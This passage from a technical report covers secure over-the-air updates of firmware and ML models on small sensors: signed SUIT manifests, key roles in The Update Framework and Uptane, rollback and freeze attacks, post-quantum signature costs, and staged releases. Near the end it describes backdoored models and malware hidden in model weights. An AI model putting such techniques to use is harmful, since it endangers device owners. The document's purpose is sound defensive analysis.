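2. Check Class Identifier: confirm that the sensor is the right product.
3. Fetch: download the new image into the spare slot.
4. Verify Image: hash the contents of that slot and compare the result with the hash in the manifest.
5. Invoke: run the new image.

The maker hashes the manifest and signs that hash. The manifest contains the hash of the image, so the signature covers the image indirectly. If an attacker changes one weight in the image, the image no longer matches the manifest, and if the attacker then updates the hash in the manifest, the manifest no longer matches the signature. The signature is the same size whether the image is 20 KB or 20 MB.

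The signature covers the commands too, so the device can verify who ordered the installation, a protection that the DoFun head units lacked.

### The checks in order

The sensor fetches the manifest before the payload (the new image or model). A manifest is small, so downloading a forged one uses little battery. This matters because radio traffic accounts for most of the energy an update uses. In *HASAC*, a design for battery-powered meters and similar devices, Duttagupta warns that attackers could trigger repeated downloads to drain the battery.

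Next, the sensor checks the manifest's signature against a public key that the maker installed at the factory. Moran and colleagues require this check before the device interprets any other part of the manifest. Code that interprets incoming data often has flaws, and a carefully malformed file can sometimes take over a device that is still reading it. Checking the signature first keeps strangers from reaching that code. This step would have stopped the false update in the Minerva analysis.

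SUIT also accepts a message authentication code in place of a signature. A maker that put the same secret key for these codes in every sensor would repeat the mistake that left the Philips Hue lamps open to attack.

The draft lets a device keep a list of what each key may change, so a maker could give an outside machine-learning supplier a key that works for the model but not for the firmware. Someone who stole the supplier's key could still do harm by replacing the model, but could not replace the radio software.

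The sensor then checks whether the update is meant for it. Suppose a maker sells an indoor and an outdoor sensor with different microphones and signs updates for both with one key. An attacker could send the outdoor image to indoor sensors without forging anything, and might disable them. Checking the vendor and class identifiers prevents this. The draft says a device "should" confirm that these two checks are present, which is weaker than its "must" for the signature.

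The device must also reject any manifest whose sequence number is lower than that of its current manifest, which blocks simple rollback attacks. The device accepts an equal number, so a sensor that lost power halfway through an update can apply the same manifest again. The maker can add an expiry time, but this helps only if the device has a trustworthy clock.

The sensor then downloads the payload, which can come from any server because the manifest already contains the correct hash. According to the draft, an intruder who takes over a download server can therefore at most block updates. PlushDaemon's redirection would also fail here, since the substituted file would have the wrong hash.

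Writing to a spare slot keeps the working version intact until the new one has passed its checks. On many microcontrollers, the maker has to build a separate image for each slot. The processor runs code directly from flash, and the compiler has fixed the addresses inside the image, so an image built for slot A will not run from slot B. The manifest can describe both builds and include a test of which slot is free, so the sensor downloads the right one.

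When the sensor restarts, the bootloader repeats the signature and compatibility checks and verifies the image again before running it. This second round, known as secure boot, catches changes made after installation, for instance by someone who rewrote the flash by cable or used a flaw in the running software. Checking a signature at every start takes energy, so the draft lets the bootloader attach its own authentication code to the manifest after one full check and check that code instead of the signature from then on, provided it can protect the key.

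The signature check is reliable only if nobody has altered the bootloader or the factory-installed key. Duttagupta assumes that both are intact and leaves physical attacks out of scope. This is reasonable for a water meter in a locked pit, but less so for a doorbell that passers-by can reach.

Last, the device confirms the new version or returns to an earlier one. In their draft, Moran and colleagues list events that can count as failure, such as a crash or the expiry of a watchdog timer, which restarts the chip when the software stops resetting it. After a failure, the device may choose the next-newest valid manifest, though they warn that this may not suit every product, partly because an earlier version can restore an old flaw. The device can also record the result of each command in a report, so the maker could learn, for example, that 3% of a fleet failed at the hash comparison.

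A power cut can interrupt any of these steps, so the draft requires a device to be able to resume or restart an update. The maker can meet this requirement with a recovery image, a log of completed commands, or a manifest that can be safely repeated.

### An unfinished standard

The June 2026 text is draft 37, and the IETF has apparently not yet published the format as an RFC, a finished document. An earlier version, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication, where it was waiting for other documents that it cites. In spring 2026, Cooley (2026) wrote to the working group's mailing list that a final check of the whole set of documents might make sense after such a long wait. A companion document on managing updates, *Update Management Extensions for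 Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026), was still a draft on 7 August.

The delay probably matters less for security than for compatibility. The main design is unlikely to change much now, but software written for an early draft may need updating. The 2024 version of *suit update*, an example program for the small operating system RIOT, followed draft 9 and came with a warning not to treat the code as ready for production. A manufacturer that copied the example into a product would have started 28 drafts behind the June text.

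### Where a correct signature still leaves a broken model

A model depends on preprocessing code, which turns raw sound into the numbers that enter the model, and a runtime, which carries out the model's calculations. If the maker updates the model but leaves an incompatible version of either on the device, the sensor can stop working properly even if every signature is valid.

Suppose the installed preprocessing code stores loudness in steps of 0.05, so it writes a loudness of 2.0 as the whole number 40. The maker trains a new model on data stored in steps of 0.1 and sends it out without updating the preprocessing code. The new model interprets 40 as 4.0, twice the real loudness. It doubles every other sound in the same way, so the sensor may start responding to a television in the next room. The update still counts as successful by the usual measure, because the sensor boots and reconnects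 normally.

*TinyMLDelta Brings Safe, Lightweight Updates to Edge AI* describes a partial defence. Besides memory and operations, the tool checks the runtime's interface version and the format of the model's inputs and outputs, and it rejects a patch that is incompatible. A format check could catch the loudness error if the format includes the step size, but it would not catch a new noise filter in the preprocessing code, because the filtered numbers have the same shape and type as the unfiltered ones.

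SUIT has a more general mechanism called a component set, which is a group of components that a device must update together. If the maker declares the model and its preprocessing code to be one set, the device should check that the manifest has a hash and a payload for each. This prevents mismatched versions, but the maker has to send both every time either one changes.

A functional test would catch more. The sensor could store a short recording of the keyword, run it through the new preprocessing code and model, and confirm the update only if the score is correct. One second of audio at 16,000 two-byte samples per second takes 32 KB. Storing preprocessed audio would take much less space, but the test would then skip the preprocessing code, which also needs testing. A single recording is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, so the test would expose a gross mismatch but almost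 certainly miss a backdoor.

#### Checking the assembled result

Checking the signature on a partial or delta update doesn't verify the model that will run, because the device builds that model by combining the update with the version it already has. For example, a sensor running version 4 of a model might be switched off during the release of version 5, which replaces the second layer. Version 6 then replaces the third layer with one trained to work with version 5's second layer. When the sensor receives the version 6 layer, the signature is valid and the layer's hash is correct, but the resulting model is a combination of layers that nobody trained or tested together.

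To check a partial update, the device needs a hash of the complete model as it should look after the update. If the assembled model does not match, the device discards it. Alternatively, the manifest can include the expected hash of each unchanged layer and use the Verify Image command to check them, so the device can detect a mismatch in those layers before it downloads anything. For layers, this works better than declaring the whole network a component set, because that would require a payload for every layer and defeat the purpose of a partial update.

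In Duttagupta's HASAC scheme, the server cuts the firmware into 1 KB segments, compresses those that shrink enough to justify it, and encrypts each one with a proof of authenticity. The device checks each segment on arrival, decompresses it if necessary and writes it to a reserved area of flash. When all the segments are in place, the device hashes the rebuilt image and compares the result with the signed manifest. Checking each segment lets the device detect tampering after wasting at most 1 KB of download, and the final hash lets it detect segments that are missing, repeated or out of order.

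Interruptions are riskiest during a delta update that overwrites the old version in place. Each step destroys some of the data the device needs to compute the new version, so the device cannot start again after a power cut. Moran and colleagues require these steps to be resumable or reversible.

### RIOT-ML

*RIOT-ML* (Huang, Zandberg and colleagues, 2025) applies SUIT to models on microcontrollers. It combines the RIOT operating system with a compiler that turns models into code for many kinds of chip, tools to measure how models perform, a secure update system and a public collection of test boards. A developer can compile a retrained model, measure it on real hardware and send it out as a signed update without assembling the tools separately. The paper reports initial experiments on boards with several processor designs and network arrangements, so it is better evidence that the approach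 works in a laboratory than that it keeps working for years in the field.

The toolkit can update the whole firmware, the whole model or a single layer. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* recommends replacing the whole model for major changes. Single-layer updates are the most exposed to the mixed-version problem described above.

Unlike a model file that the device reads as data, a compiled model contains machine code, which can do whatever the device allows if it is malicious. Fort and colleagues try to contain partial updates on the same operating system by running each updated piece in its own enclosure. Their design combines a memory partition, whose code has been mathematically proven correct, with a tiny virtual machine. It needs a chip with a memory protection unit, the hardware that enforces the boundaries between memory regions. With this kind of enclosure, a bad update that passed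 the signature check would not expose the whole device.

### Signatures from model hubs

A larger model usually consists of several files of weights, plus files that hold a description of its structure, its settings and perhaps a list of labels. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published Model Signing, a format for signing such collections of files. The publisher hashes every file, puts the names and hashes in a list and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and compare the results with the signed list.

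The signature needs to cover all the files in the update, not just the weights. Suppose a keyword model has two outputs, and a separate label file names them "keyword" on line 1 and "background" on line 2. An attacker who swaps the two lines reverses the sensor's behaviour without changing the weights. If the device checks every file against a signed list of hashes, the altered label file no longer matches its hash and verification fails.

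The OpenSSF format suits model hubs, the websites where developers publish and download models. None of the device update systems in this section use it. SUIT has its own signature structure, which RIOT-ML uses, HASAC has its own signed manifest, and TinyMLDelta plans to use a shared-key code. A phone or a car computer has enough storage and processing power to verify an OpenSSF signature on a downloaded model folder, but it is unclear whether any commercial product does so.

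A small sensor cannot check an update against the publisher's signature because the device maker changes the model before sending it. The maker downloads the signed model, shrinks its weights to 8 bits, compiles it and links it into a firmware image. The result no longer matches the publisher's hashes, so the maker has to verify the publisher's signature before converting the model, then sign the finished image with its own key. The sensor can confirm that the maker approved the image, but not that the image came from the published model. If someone altered the model on the maker's build server after the maker verified the first signature but before it added the second, both signatures would still be valid.

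Makers could narrow this gap by recording which published model went into each image and making the conversion repeatable, so that an outsider who runs the same steps gets the same bytes. Auditors could then check that an image was built from the recorded model, even though the sensor cannot.

### Fitting the checks into one megabyte

The verification software fits on the 1 MB chip that Huckelberry and colleagues describe. The 687 KB keyword-spotting model and RIOT-ML's 55 KB of update code leave about 258 KB for the application, the operating system and the preprocessing code, counting 1 MB as 1,000 KB.

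A second copy of the model does not fit. If everything except the model and the update code takes 100 KB, two full images fit only when the model shrinks to about 345 KB. Storing the model separately, so that only the model needs a second slot, raises the limit to about 422 KB. Some keyword models take less than 100 KB, so a second copy of them fits.

A maker who wants to keep the large model has a few options, the most straightforward of which is to add an external flash chip. The sensor downloads the new image to that chip, verifies it there and copies it into internal flash. The chip also keeps the old version as a backup. The extra chip costs money, and an attacker with physical access can target it more easily than the processor's own memory. The sensor should therefore verify an image again after copying it into internal flash, including when it restores the old version.

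The sensor can save storage by overwriting the model in place and keeping only a small recovery program that can connect and download again. The 55 KB of update code already provides most of the functions this program needs. The sensor has no working model from when overwriting begins until the new model passes its checks. To go back to the old model, the sensor has to download it again, and the maker has to release it under a new sequence number, or the sensor will reject it as a rollback.

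A device that overwrites its old model in place also has to erase that model before it can fully check the new one. It can verify the manifest first, but it can compute the payload's hash only after the whole payload has arrived. An attacker on the network who corrupts the last packet can therefore leave the device without any model, though they cannot install a false one. Authenticating each segment separately, as HASAC does, prevents the device from writing corrupted segments, but does not help if the attacker cuts the connection halfway.

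Layer updates need less memory as well as less radio traffic. If one layer takes 50 KB, the sensor can keep both the old and new versions within the 258 KB and switch back if necessary.

Verification also takes time at each start. Duttagupta measured how fast a common type of microcontroller can decrypt and authenticate data. It processed about 104 KB per second with the standard AES cipher in software, 629 KB per second with a cipher designed for software, and 2,770 KB per second with a hardware encryption unit. Hashing is a different calculation, but if it ran at similar speeds, checking the 687 KB model would take between a quarter of a second and about seven seconds. Seven seconds is tolerable for a sensor that restarts once a year, but a device that cuts its own power between measurements would need the hardware unit or a less frequent check.

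### Are post-quantum signatures too large for slow radio links?

A sufficiently large quantum computer could use the public key to work out the secret key behind most of today's signatures. Because sensors may stay in service for well over a decade, *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (Banegas, 2021) compared conventional and post-quantum signatures in RIOT's version of SUIT. Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist such computers, and one of the schemes compared later became a US standard called ML-DSA.

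ML-DSA signatures are much larger than those of Ed25519, a widely used conventional scheme. The smallest version of ML-DSA has a 2,420-byte signature and a 1,312-byte public key, and the largest has a 4,627-byte signature, according to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026). Ed25519 needs 64 bytes for a signature and 32 for a public key, according to *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026).

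Kamath, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap*, argue that this rules out real-time signed model updates over NB-IoT, a slow mobile-network service for sensors and meters. They calculate the transmission time of a signature as

time = (bytes ÷ 125, rounded up) × 86 milliseconds,

where 125 bytes is the largest packet and 86 milliseconds is the time to send one. With 16 bytes of overhead, the signature fills 20 packets and takes 1.72 seconds. They conclude that operators have to choose between security and timeliness.

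The example payload is about 700 KB. By the same formula, it fills 5,600 packets and takes 482 seconds, or about eight minutes, to send. The ML-DSA signature adds 1.72 seconds, or 0.36%. An Ed25519 signature would fit in one packet, so switching from Ed25519 to ML-DSA adds about 1.6 seconds. Kamath and colleagues compare the 1.72 seconds with a one-millisecond target for urgent messages on future networks, but on this link the payload alone would take nearly half a million times as long as that target.

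In the example, devices send training results to a server, whereas a model update goes from the server to the device. The proportion stays the same if both parts of the transmission use the same link.

Other estimates of the link speed lead to the same conclusion. *Practical Post-Quantum Cryptography for Bandwidth Constrained or Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026) assumes 200-byte packets that take 80 milliseconds to send and hold 120 bytes of content. At that rate, the signature takes 1.68 seconds and the payload just under eight minutes. For a weak signal, the paper multiplies both times by 7.5 to allow for repeats and inefficiency, which gives about 13 seconds for the signature and about 58 minutes for the payload.

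Duttagupta's figures come from measurements on a real NB-IoT modem. Each kilobyte took 1,150 milliseconds to receive, 850 to pass from the modem to the processor over a serial cable, and 85 to decrypt and store. At that rate, a 700 KB payload takes about 24 minutes and the signature about five seconds. Duttagupta tested encryption but not signature checking, so checking an ML-DSA signature would add processing time to these figures.

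LoRaWAN is slower still. Nguyen reports in *Over-the-Air Firmware Update in LoRaWAN Networks* that a 120 KB firmware update takes one hour and one minute under a European rule that lets a transmitter send for at most 10% of the time. At the same average rate, the signature would take about 74 seconds, or 2% of the update time.

#### When the signature does matter

The claim has more force for small updates. The table uses the packet size and timing from Kamath and colleagues.

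| Payload | Time to send it | Extra time for an ML-DSA signature (1.72 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.7 seconds | 250% |
| 10 KB | 7 seconds | 25% |
| 100 KB | 69 seconds | 2.5% |
| 700 KB | 8 minutes | 0.4% |

The signature would be larger than a patch to a few hundred weights. Makers have good reason to want patches that small, because the payload drains the battery. Duttagupta models an underground meter whose network repeats every transmission 128 times. Extending that model to a 700 KB payload gives an energy use of about 3,100 joules, nearly a quarter of the roughly 13,000 joules in the battery that Kamath and colleagues describe as standard for such sensors. The signature alone would use less than 0.1% of the battery's energy. Duttagupta reports that operators often delay or skip updates to save battery, which leaves known flaws in place.

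To reduce the overhead, Kamath and colleagues propose one signature for a batch of updates. With 20 updates per signature, each update's share of the signature is 121 bytes and fits in a single packet. They acknowledge that one compromised signature would then authenticate several updates. A worse problem, for a device that installs updates as they arrive, is that the signer cannot produce the signature until all 20 exist, so the device would have to store or run the first one unverified until the last was ready. Their formula also gives the same result whatever the order of the hashes, so the signature would not show which update came first. Sending fewer, larger patches would save as much without either problem.

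Post-quantum signatures add more data to secure connections than to signed files. When a device opens an HTTPS connection, the server sends a chain of certificates, each with its own key and signature. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI* puts a typical chain at about 17,500 bytes with a mid-sized version of ML-DSA, against roughly 550 bytes with Ed25519. On the NB-IoT link above, the larger chain takes 12 seconds to receive instead of less than half a second, and the device must receive it again whenever it needs the full exchange. A signed manifest needs only one signature per update, and the public key is already on the device.

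A maker can switch from Ed25519 to ML-DSA gradually. SUIT lets a manifest carry several signatures over the same hash, so one release can have an Ed25519 signature for older sensors and an ML-DSA signature for newer ones. Newer sensors have to require the ML-DSA signature, because if they accepted either, an attacker would only need to forge the weaker one. Older sensors can gain support for ML-DSA only through an update. Only Ed25519 will protect that update, so the maker has to send it before anyone can forge an Ed25519 signature.

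## Stolen keys, old versions and faulty releases

A device can run every check correctly and still install a harmful update. Someone may have stolen the signing key, the signed file may be an old version with a known flaw, or the maker may have signed a faulty release.

### When an attacker can sign

In August 2008 an intruder broke into a system that the Linux company Red Hat used to sign its software, and signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believes the intruder never obtained the key, which was inside custom hardware. But Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that an attacker who can get any file signed is as dangerous as one who holds the key, and that Red Hat's customers had no secure way to stop trusting the malicious files.

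Around the same time, an intruder got into the signing server of Fedora, another version of Linux. Fedora then sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder had obtained the old key, they could have sent out a false replacement in the same way. More recently, in the ShadowHammer attack, someone abused a valid certificate belonging to the computer maker ASUS to distribute tampered updates, as Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights*.

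Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework to limit what a thief can do with any one key. It divides the authority to sign among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role lists the keys that devices should trust for every role, including its own.
- The targets role signs the hashes of the update files.
- The release role signs a list of the current versions of the other signed files, so that an attacker cannot combine files from different dates.
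- The timestamp role signs a short-lived note of which release list is the newest.

The risk from a key is the chance of its theft multiplied by the damage a thief could do with it. The timestamp key has to sign automatically and often, so it sits on a networked machine and has very little power. The root keys have the most power, so their holders keep them offline and rarely use them. The table covers the case where the thief can also answer devices' requests for updates.

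| Keys the thief holds | Install a malicious update | Hide new updates | Mix files from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Release | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and release | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, the protection is often weaker than the table suggests. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that some projects will automate the release role too. In those projects, anyone who breaks into the server gets both of its keys, leaving only the targets keys to protect the devices.

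### Two signatures out of three

The framework also lets a role require several signatures. Suppose a sensor maker gives root keys A, B and C to three employees, who keep them on separate offline machines. Its sensors accept a new root file only if it is signed with at least two of those keys. A thief who copies only C can't get the sensors to accept a forged root file.

1. The thief writes a root file that lists the thief's own keys and signs it with C. The sensor finds one valid signature, needs two, and rejects the file.
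2. The maker discovers the theft and writes root file 2, which replaces C with a new key, D.
3. The holders of A and B sign it. The Update Framework requires enough signatures from the keys in the old root file and enough from the keys in the new one. A and B are in both files, so their two signatures meet both conditions.
4. The sensor accepts root file 2 and stops trusting C.

A sensor stored in a warehouse for years can catch up by downloading every root file it missed and checking each against the previous one.

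The thief can still use key C after this by stealing B as well. A sensor that never received root file 2 will then accept a false root file signed with B and C. There could be many such sensors, since few devices in Ebbers's sample ran the newest firmware. The maker can prevent this by replacing all three keys at once and destroying A and B after using them to sign the replacement. Old sensors can still check the existing signatures, but the thief can no longer steal A or B.

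Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent. If the maker signs with a single key, there is a 5% chance that a thief can sign in its place. If signing requires two of three keys, the chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Requiring both of two keys lowers it to 0.25%, but if the maker loses either key, it can no longer sign a replacement. These percentages are invented, and Samuel and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the real ones. The assumption of independence matters more, because keeping all three keys on one laptop is no safer than having a single key.

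The Update Framework's specification advises the maker to assume that thieves who get two of the three keys have taken over the devices, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. A threshold also doesn't protect against careless signers. If all three employees sign whatever the build server gives them, an intruder on that server can get a malicious update signed without stealing any keys.

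### Uptane

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. The car maker runs two repositories. The Image repository holds the software, and people sign its file lists with offline keys, perhaps once or twice a month. The Director repository automatically looks up what each car contains and signs instructions that assign an image to each computer. The car's main computer accepts an image only if both repositories list the same file with the same hash and size.

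An intruder who takes over the Director can therefore order only software that the maker or a supplier has already signed. With this arrangement, the attackers could not have used DoFun's update service to install JarService unless they could also sign for the Image repository. They could still have ordered incompatible combinations of genuine software.

Justin Cappos, who helped to develop both frameworks, has said that other update systems "give up everything" after a compromise, according to LWN. Uptane does better than that if the intruder controls only the Director repository. Its threat model assumes that attackers never control both repositories, and it doesn't cover malware already inside a trusted package. Weaker computers in the car may check only the Director's list and rely on the main computer to make the full comparison.

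The deployment guide for Uptane suggests requiring five of eight administrators to sign a root file, and three of four keys to sign the main list of images. If thieves get enough of the Image repository's keys, the guide recommends that owners take their cars to a dealership, because without trusted hardware the maker cannot be sure a remote repair has worked. A maker of cheap sensors has no dealerships, so a similar theft might force it to replace the products. The guide also has no specific advice yet for parts that owners add later, such as some of the DoFun head units.

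The extra files can be a burden for small devices. When Samuel and colleagues tried their framework on a public collection of over 8,000 Python libraries, the release list came to about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. The keyword sensor could not have stored that list, though a maker with a dozen products would have a far shorter one.

### Public logs of signatures

A maker can use a public log of signatures to discover that someone else is signing in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the tool for OpenSSF's Model Signing project, which recommends such a log as the default. The training system proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into the log, and the publisher distributes the model with proof that the log contains them. There is no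 long-lived signing key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the training system's account could still obtain a certificate.

The log records a rogue signature like a genuine one, so the maker has to compare the entries with its own release records, spot any model it didn't release, and withdraw it. Any device that fetched the model in the meantime may already be running it. A device could wait a day before installing any update, which would give the maker time to react but also delay urgent fixes.

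Logging helps only if devices reject updates without proof that they were logged, since otherwise an attacker with a stolen key can sign an update and not log it. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which keeps the proof small. In a log with a million entries, proving that one is present takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

### Old versions and hidden versions

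A rollback attack needs no stolen key. Suppose version 5 of a phone's face-unlock model accepts a printed photograph, and version 6 fixes this. The maker's signature on version 5 remains valid, so an attacker who kept a copy can offer it to the phone again. A version counter, such as SUIT's sequence number, blocks this attack.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the update practices of 23 vendors, using manuals and other documents for 200 devices. Commercial makers such as Cisco, TP-Link and Huawei generally block rollback, while open-source projects such as OpenWrt typically do not. The code can still fail to do what the documents describe. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in one implementation of The Update Framework, which did not properly check for rollback in files other than the root file.

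A counter also fails if the attacker hides version 6, because the phone finds nothing newer than version 5 and keeps using it. This is called a freeze attack, and expiry dates let the phone detect it. The timestamp role signs a new note every day, for instance, and each note soon expires. A phone that cannot get a new note still lacks the update, but it can warn its owner that something is wrong.

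Daily notes suit phones better than battery-powered sensors. A 1 KB note every day is 365 KB a year, about half the size of the keyword model. The device also needs a clock that an attacker cannot set back. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues based on experience at Google, advises against relying on clocks where possible, because a wrong time can make a device accept expired certificates or reject valid ones. It recommends version numbers and lists of revoked keys instead. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular notes by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat.

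These objections seem weak for a phone or a car, which is online often and usually has the correct time. For the sensor, a monthly note might be a fair compromise. It would use only 12 KB a year, but an attacker could hide an update for up to a month.

The maker can also look for freeze attacks by checking which versions its cars report. In Uptane, each computer in a car signs a report of its installed version, including a number that changes every time so that nobody can reuse an old report. The maker can then see which cars are stuck on version 5. If the attacker also blocks the reports, the maker can't tell the car from one parked in a garage without reception.

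### Returning to an earlier model

A strict version counter prevents a maker from restoring the old model when the new one is worse. Retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere at once, so a version that works better in noisy kitchens may do worse with children's voices. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for sound-recognising devices that includes both rollback-protected models and a way to return devices to an earlier model.

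The maker can undo a faulty release while still blocking old versions by releasing the old weights under a new number. If version 7 performs poorly, the maker packages the weights from version 6 as version 8 and signs the result. The sensor then installs version 8 as a normal update. An attacker cannot relabel an old model this way, because the new number needs a new signature.

Re-releasing old weights requires the people who hold the offline keys to sign again. Uptane's guide calls this cumbersome but still recommends it over leaving the counter unchanged. The maker also has to test the old weights with the preprocessing code now on the devices, which may differ from the code they originally ran with. Joyner and colleagues object that banning a return to earlier versions makes recovery depend on the build system when the maker wants to fix the fault quickly.

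Faulty releases also drain device batteries. In Duttagupta's model, a 700 KB update over a weak radio link used nearly a quarter of a standard sensor battery, so a bad release and its reversal would together use almost half. If the sensor still has the old weights in its spare slot, the maker could avoid most of the energy use of the reversal by sending only a new manifest with the hash of those weights.

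Any flaw that version 7 fixed also returns in version 8, which has a valid signature and the highest version number. The maker has to decide whether version 7's poor performance is worse than the flaw.

#### A separate counter for security

Many of these reversals become easier if the device keeps a security counter separate from the version number. TF-M, open-source security software for small Arm processors, does this. The maker raises the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, and the device accepts an older version if its counter matches the current one. The firmware and the model can each have their own counter.

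Joyner and colleagues add a minimum, stored on the device, which the maker raises one release later than the fix. For the face-unlock model, it would work like this:

| Version | Change | Security number | Minimum that the phone stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accepts a printed photograph | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Rejects photographs | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Works better in dim light | 2 | 2 |

Version 6 leaves the minimum at 1, because the fix may be faulty and the phone may need to go back to version 5. Once version 6 has proved stable, version 7 raises the minimum to 2. A phone with version 7 can return to version 6, but not to version 5.

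This method depends on the maker knowing which releases matter for security, which is harder for models than for programs. A programmer usually knows when they have fixed a flaw, but retraining can remove a weakness that nobody had noticed. The maker then leaves the counter unchanged, and an attacker can bring the weakness back by reinstalling the older model. A separate counter also does not relax SUIT's rule on sequence numbers, so a maker that follows the draft must still re-release old weights to return to them.

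#### Counters as a weapon

An attacker who can sign releases, even briefly, can sign one with the highest possible version number. Devices that install it advance their counter to that number and reject every genuine update afterwards. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this a fast-forward attack.

Joyner and colleagues suggest that the maker switch to a new signing key and send a release with special code that resets the counter. They warn that this code is dangerous and that the maker should withdraw it soon after use. A reset is impossible if the chip stores its counter in fuses, which it can burn only once. They therefore recommend using fuses only to protect a small bootloader, which keeps a changeable counter for everything else.

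### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but these included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. The update was genuine, and no attacker was involved.

The faulty CrowdStrike update contained data, in the form of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, rather than program code. According to the company's root-cause analysis of August 2024, one of the new rules used a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. The mismatch had caused no trouble before because earlier rules accepted anything in the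 21st position. The tool that checked new rules missed it because it wrongly assumed that the program supplied 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file from them by hand.

Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but the rules went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since made the program check the length of the list, corrected the checking tool and widened its tests. It now releases rules in stages and lets customers control when they receive them.

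A model file is also data that a program interprets, so a maker may be tempted to release models with less care than firmware. A new model that expects 21 inputs would repeat the same fault if the preprocessing code supplied only 20.

### Staged release and automatic reversal

In a staged release, the maker sends the update to a small part of the fleet, waits and checks for problems, then sends it to more devices. Uptane's guide recommends starting with vehicles reserved for testing. If a fault crashes one device in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one that crashes (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The group has to resemble the rest of the fleet, because a test on 3,000 devices in quiet offices would show little about how the update works in kitchens.

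Delaying an update is risky when it repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. Joyner and colleagues recommend building one release system that can run as fast as an emergency might require, and slowing it down for ordinary releases. A separate system used only in emergencies may well fail when the maker needs it.

Devices can also reverse a bad update themselves if they have kept the old version. With SWUpdate, an open-source updater, the bootloader counts failed attempts to start the new software and goes back to the old version after a set number. Espressif's guide *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes a self-test for a widely used family of small chips. If the new firmware fails the test, the device returns to the previous version and does not start the failed one again.

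An attacker might trigger such a reversal, for instance by cutting the power during every start, to bring back a version with a known flaw. The embedded-Linux project Apertis therefore advises that a device revert only while an update is in progress, and never after the new version has started successfully. This protection is sensible, but most faults in a model are found only later, when the device can no longer revert automatically.

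### A model that is wrong but does not crash

A sensor whose model gives wrong answers can still start and reconnect normally, and it can pass health checks on speed and memory. A badly trained model does the same number of multiplications as a good one and produces a score in the same range. If the model misses a keyword, the sensor behaves as it would in silence, so it has no error to report.

The maker can look for a change across the fleet. Suppose 1,000 sensors get the new model, 1,000 keep the old one, and each detects about 10 keywords a day. If the new model misses 5% of the keywords that the old one detected, its group records about 9,500 detections a day instead of 10,000. Chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 140, so the maker would probably notice a drop of 500. Real households differ in how much they talk, so the maker would need more sensors or more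 days.

A fault that affects only a few people is much harder to find this way. If the new model misses half the keywords spoken in an accent that 2% of households have, the group records only 100 fewer detections, which is less than the ordinary difference. The effect is a fifth as large as before, so the maker needs about 25 times as many sensors to see it equally clearly. Testing the model before release on recordings of speakers with many accents would find this fault much sooner.

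More detections are not always good news either. A model that responds to the television would raise the count.

On a phone, the maker can run the old and new models on the same sound for a while and count how often they disagree. The maker doesn't need to know the correct answers to do this, but some disagreements will be improvements, so people still have to examine a sample. The 1 MB sensor has no room for both models, so the maker would have to compare them on larger hardware. On either device, the comparison probably wouldn't reveal a deliberate backdoor, because the two models would disagree only when someone used the trigger.

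## What a tampered model can do

Antivirus scanners look for harmful code, but a malicious model doesn't need to contain any. The maker's genuine program can run the model, and the harmful behaviour can come entirely from the weights, which a scanner can't tell from any other list of numbers. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) reports adding hidden behaviour to the models of 54 Android apps and submitting the altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. None of the engines reported a problem.

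Weights can also hide ordinary malware. Changing the last 8 bits of a 32-bit weight alters its value by at most about one part in 30,000, so a model with a million weights has room for a megabyte of unrelated data. *MalModel* (2024) hid malicious programs in the weights of models that run on phones, with little loss of performance. Such a program does nothing until other code extracts and runs it.

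Tampering with the model itself can have four effects:

- The model gives wrong answers on all inputs.
- The model gives wrong answers only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. This is a backdoor.
- The answers stay right, but each one takes more time or energy.
- The model file exploits a flaw in the program that reads it, which can give the attacker control of more than the model.

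### Wrong answers on every input

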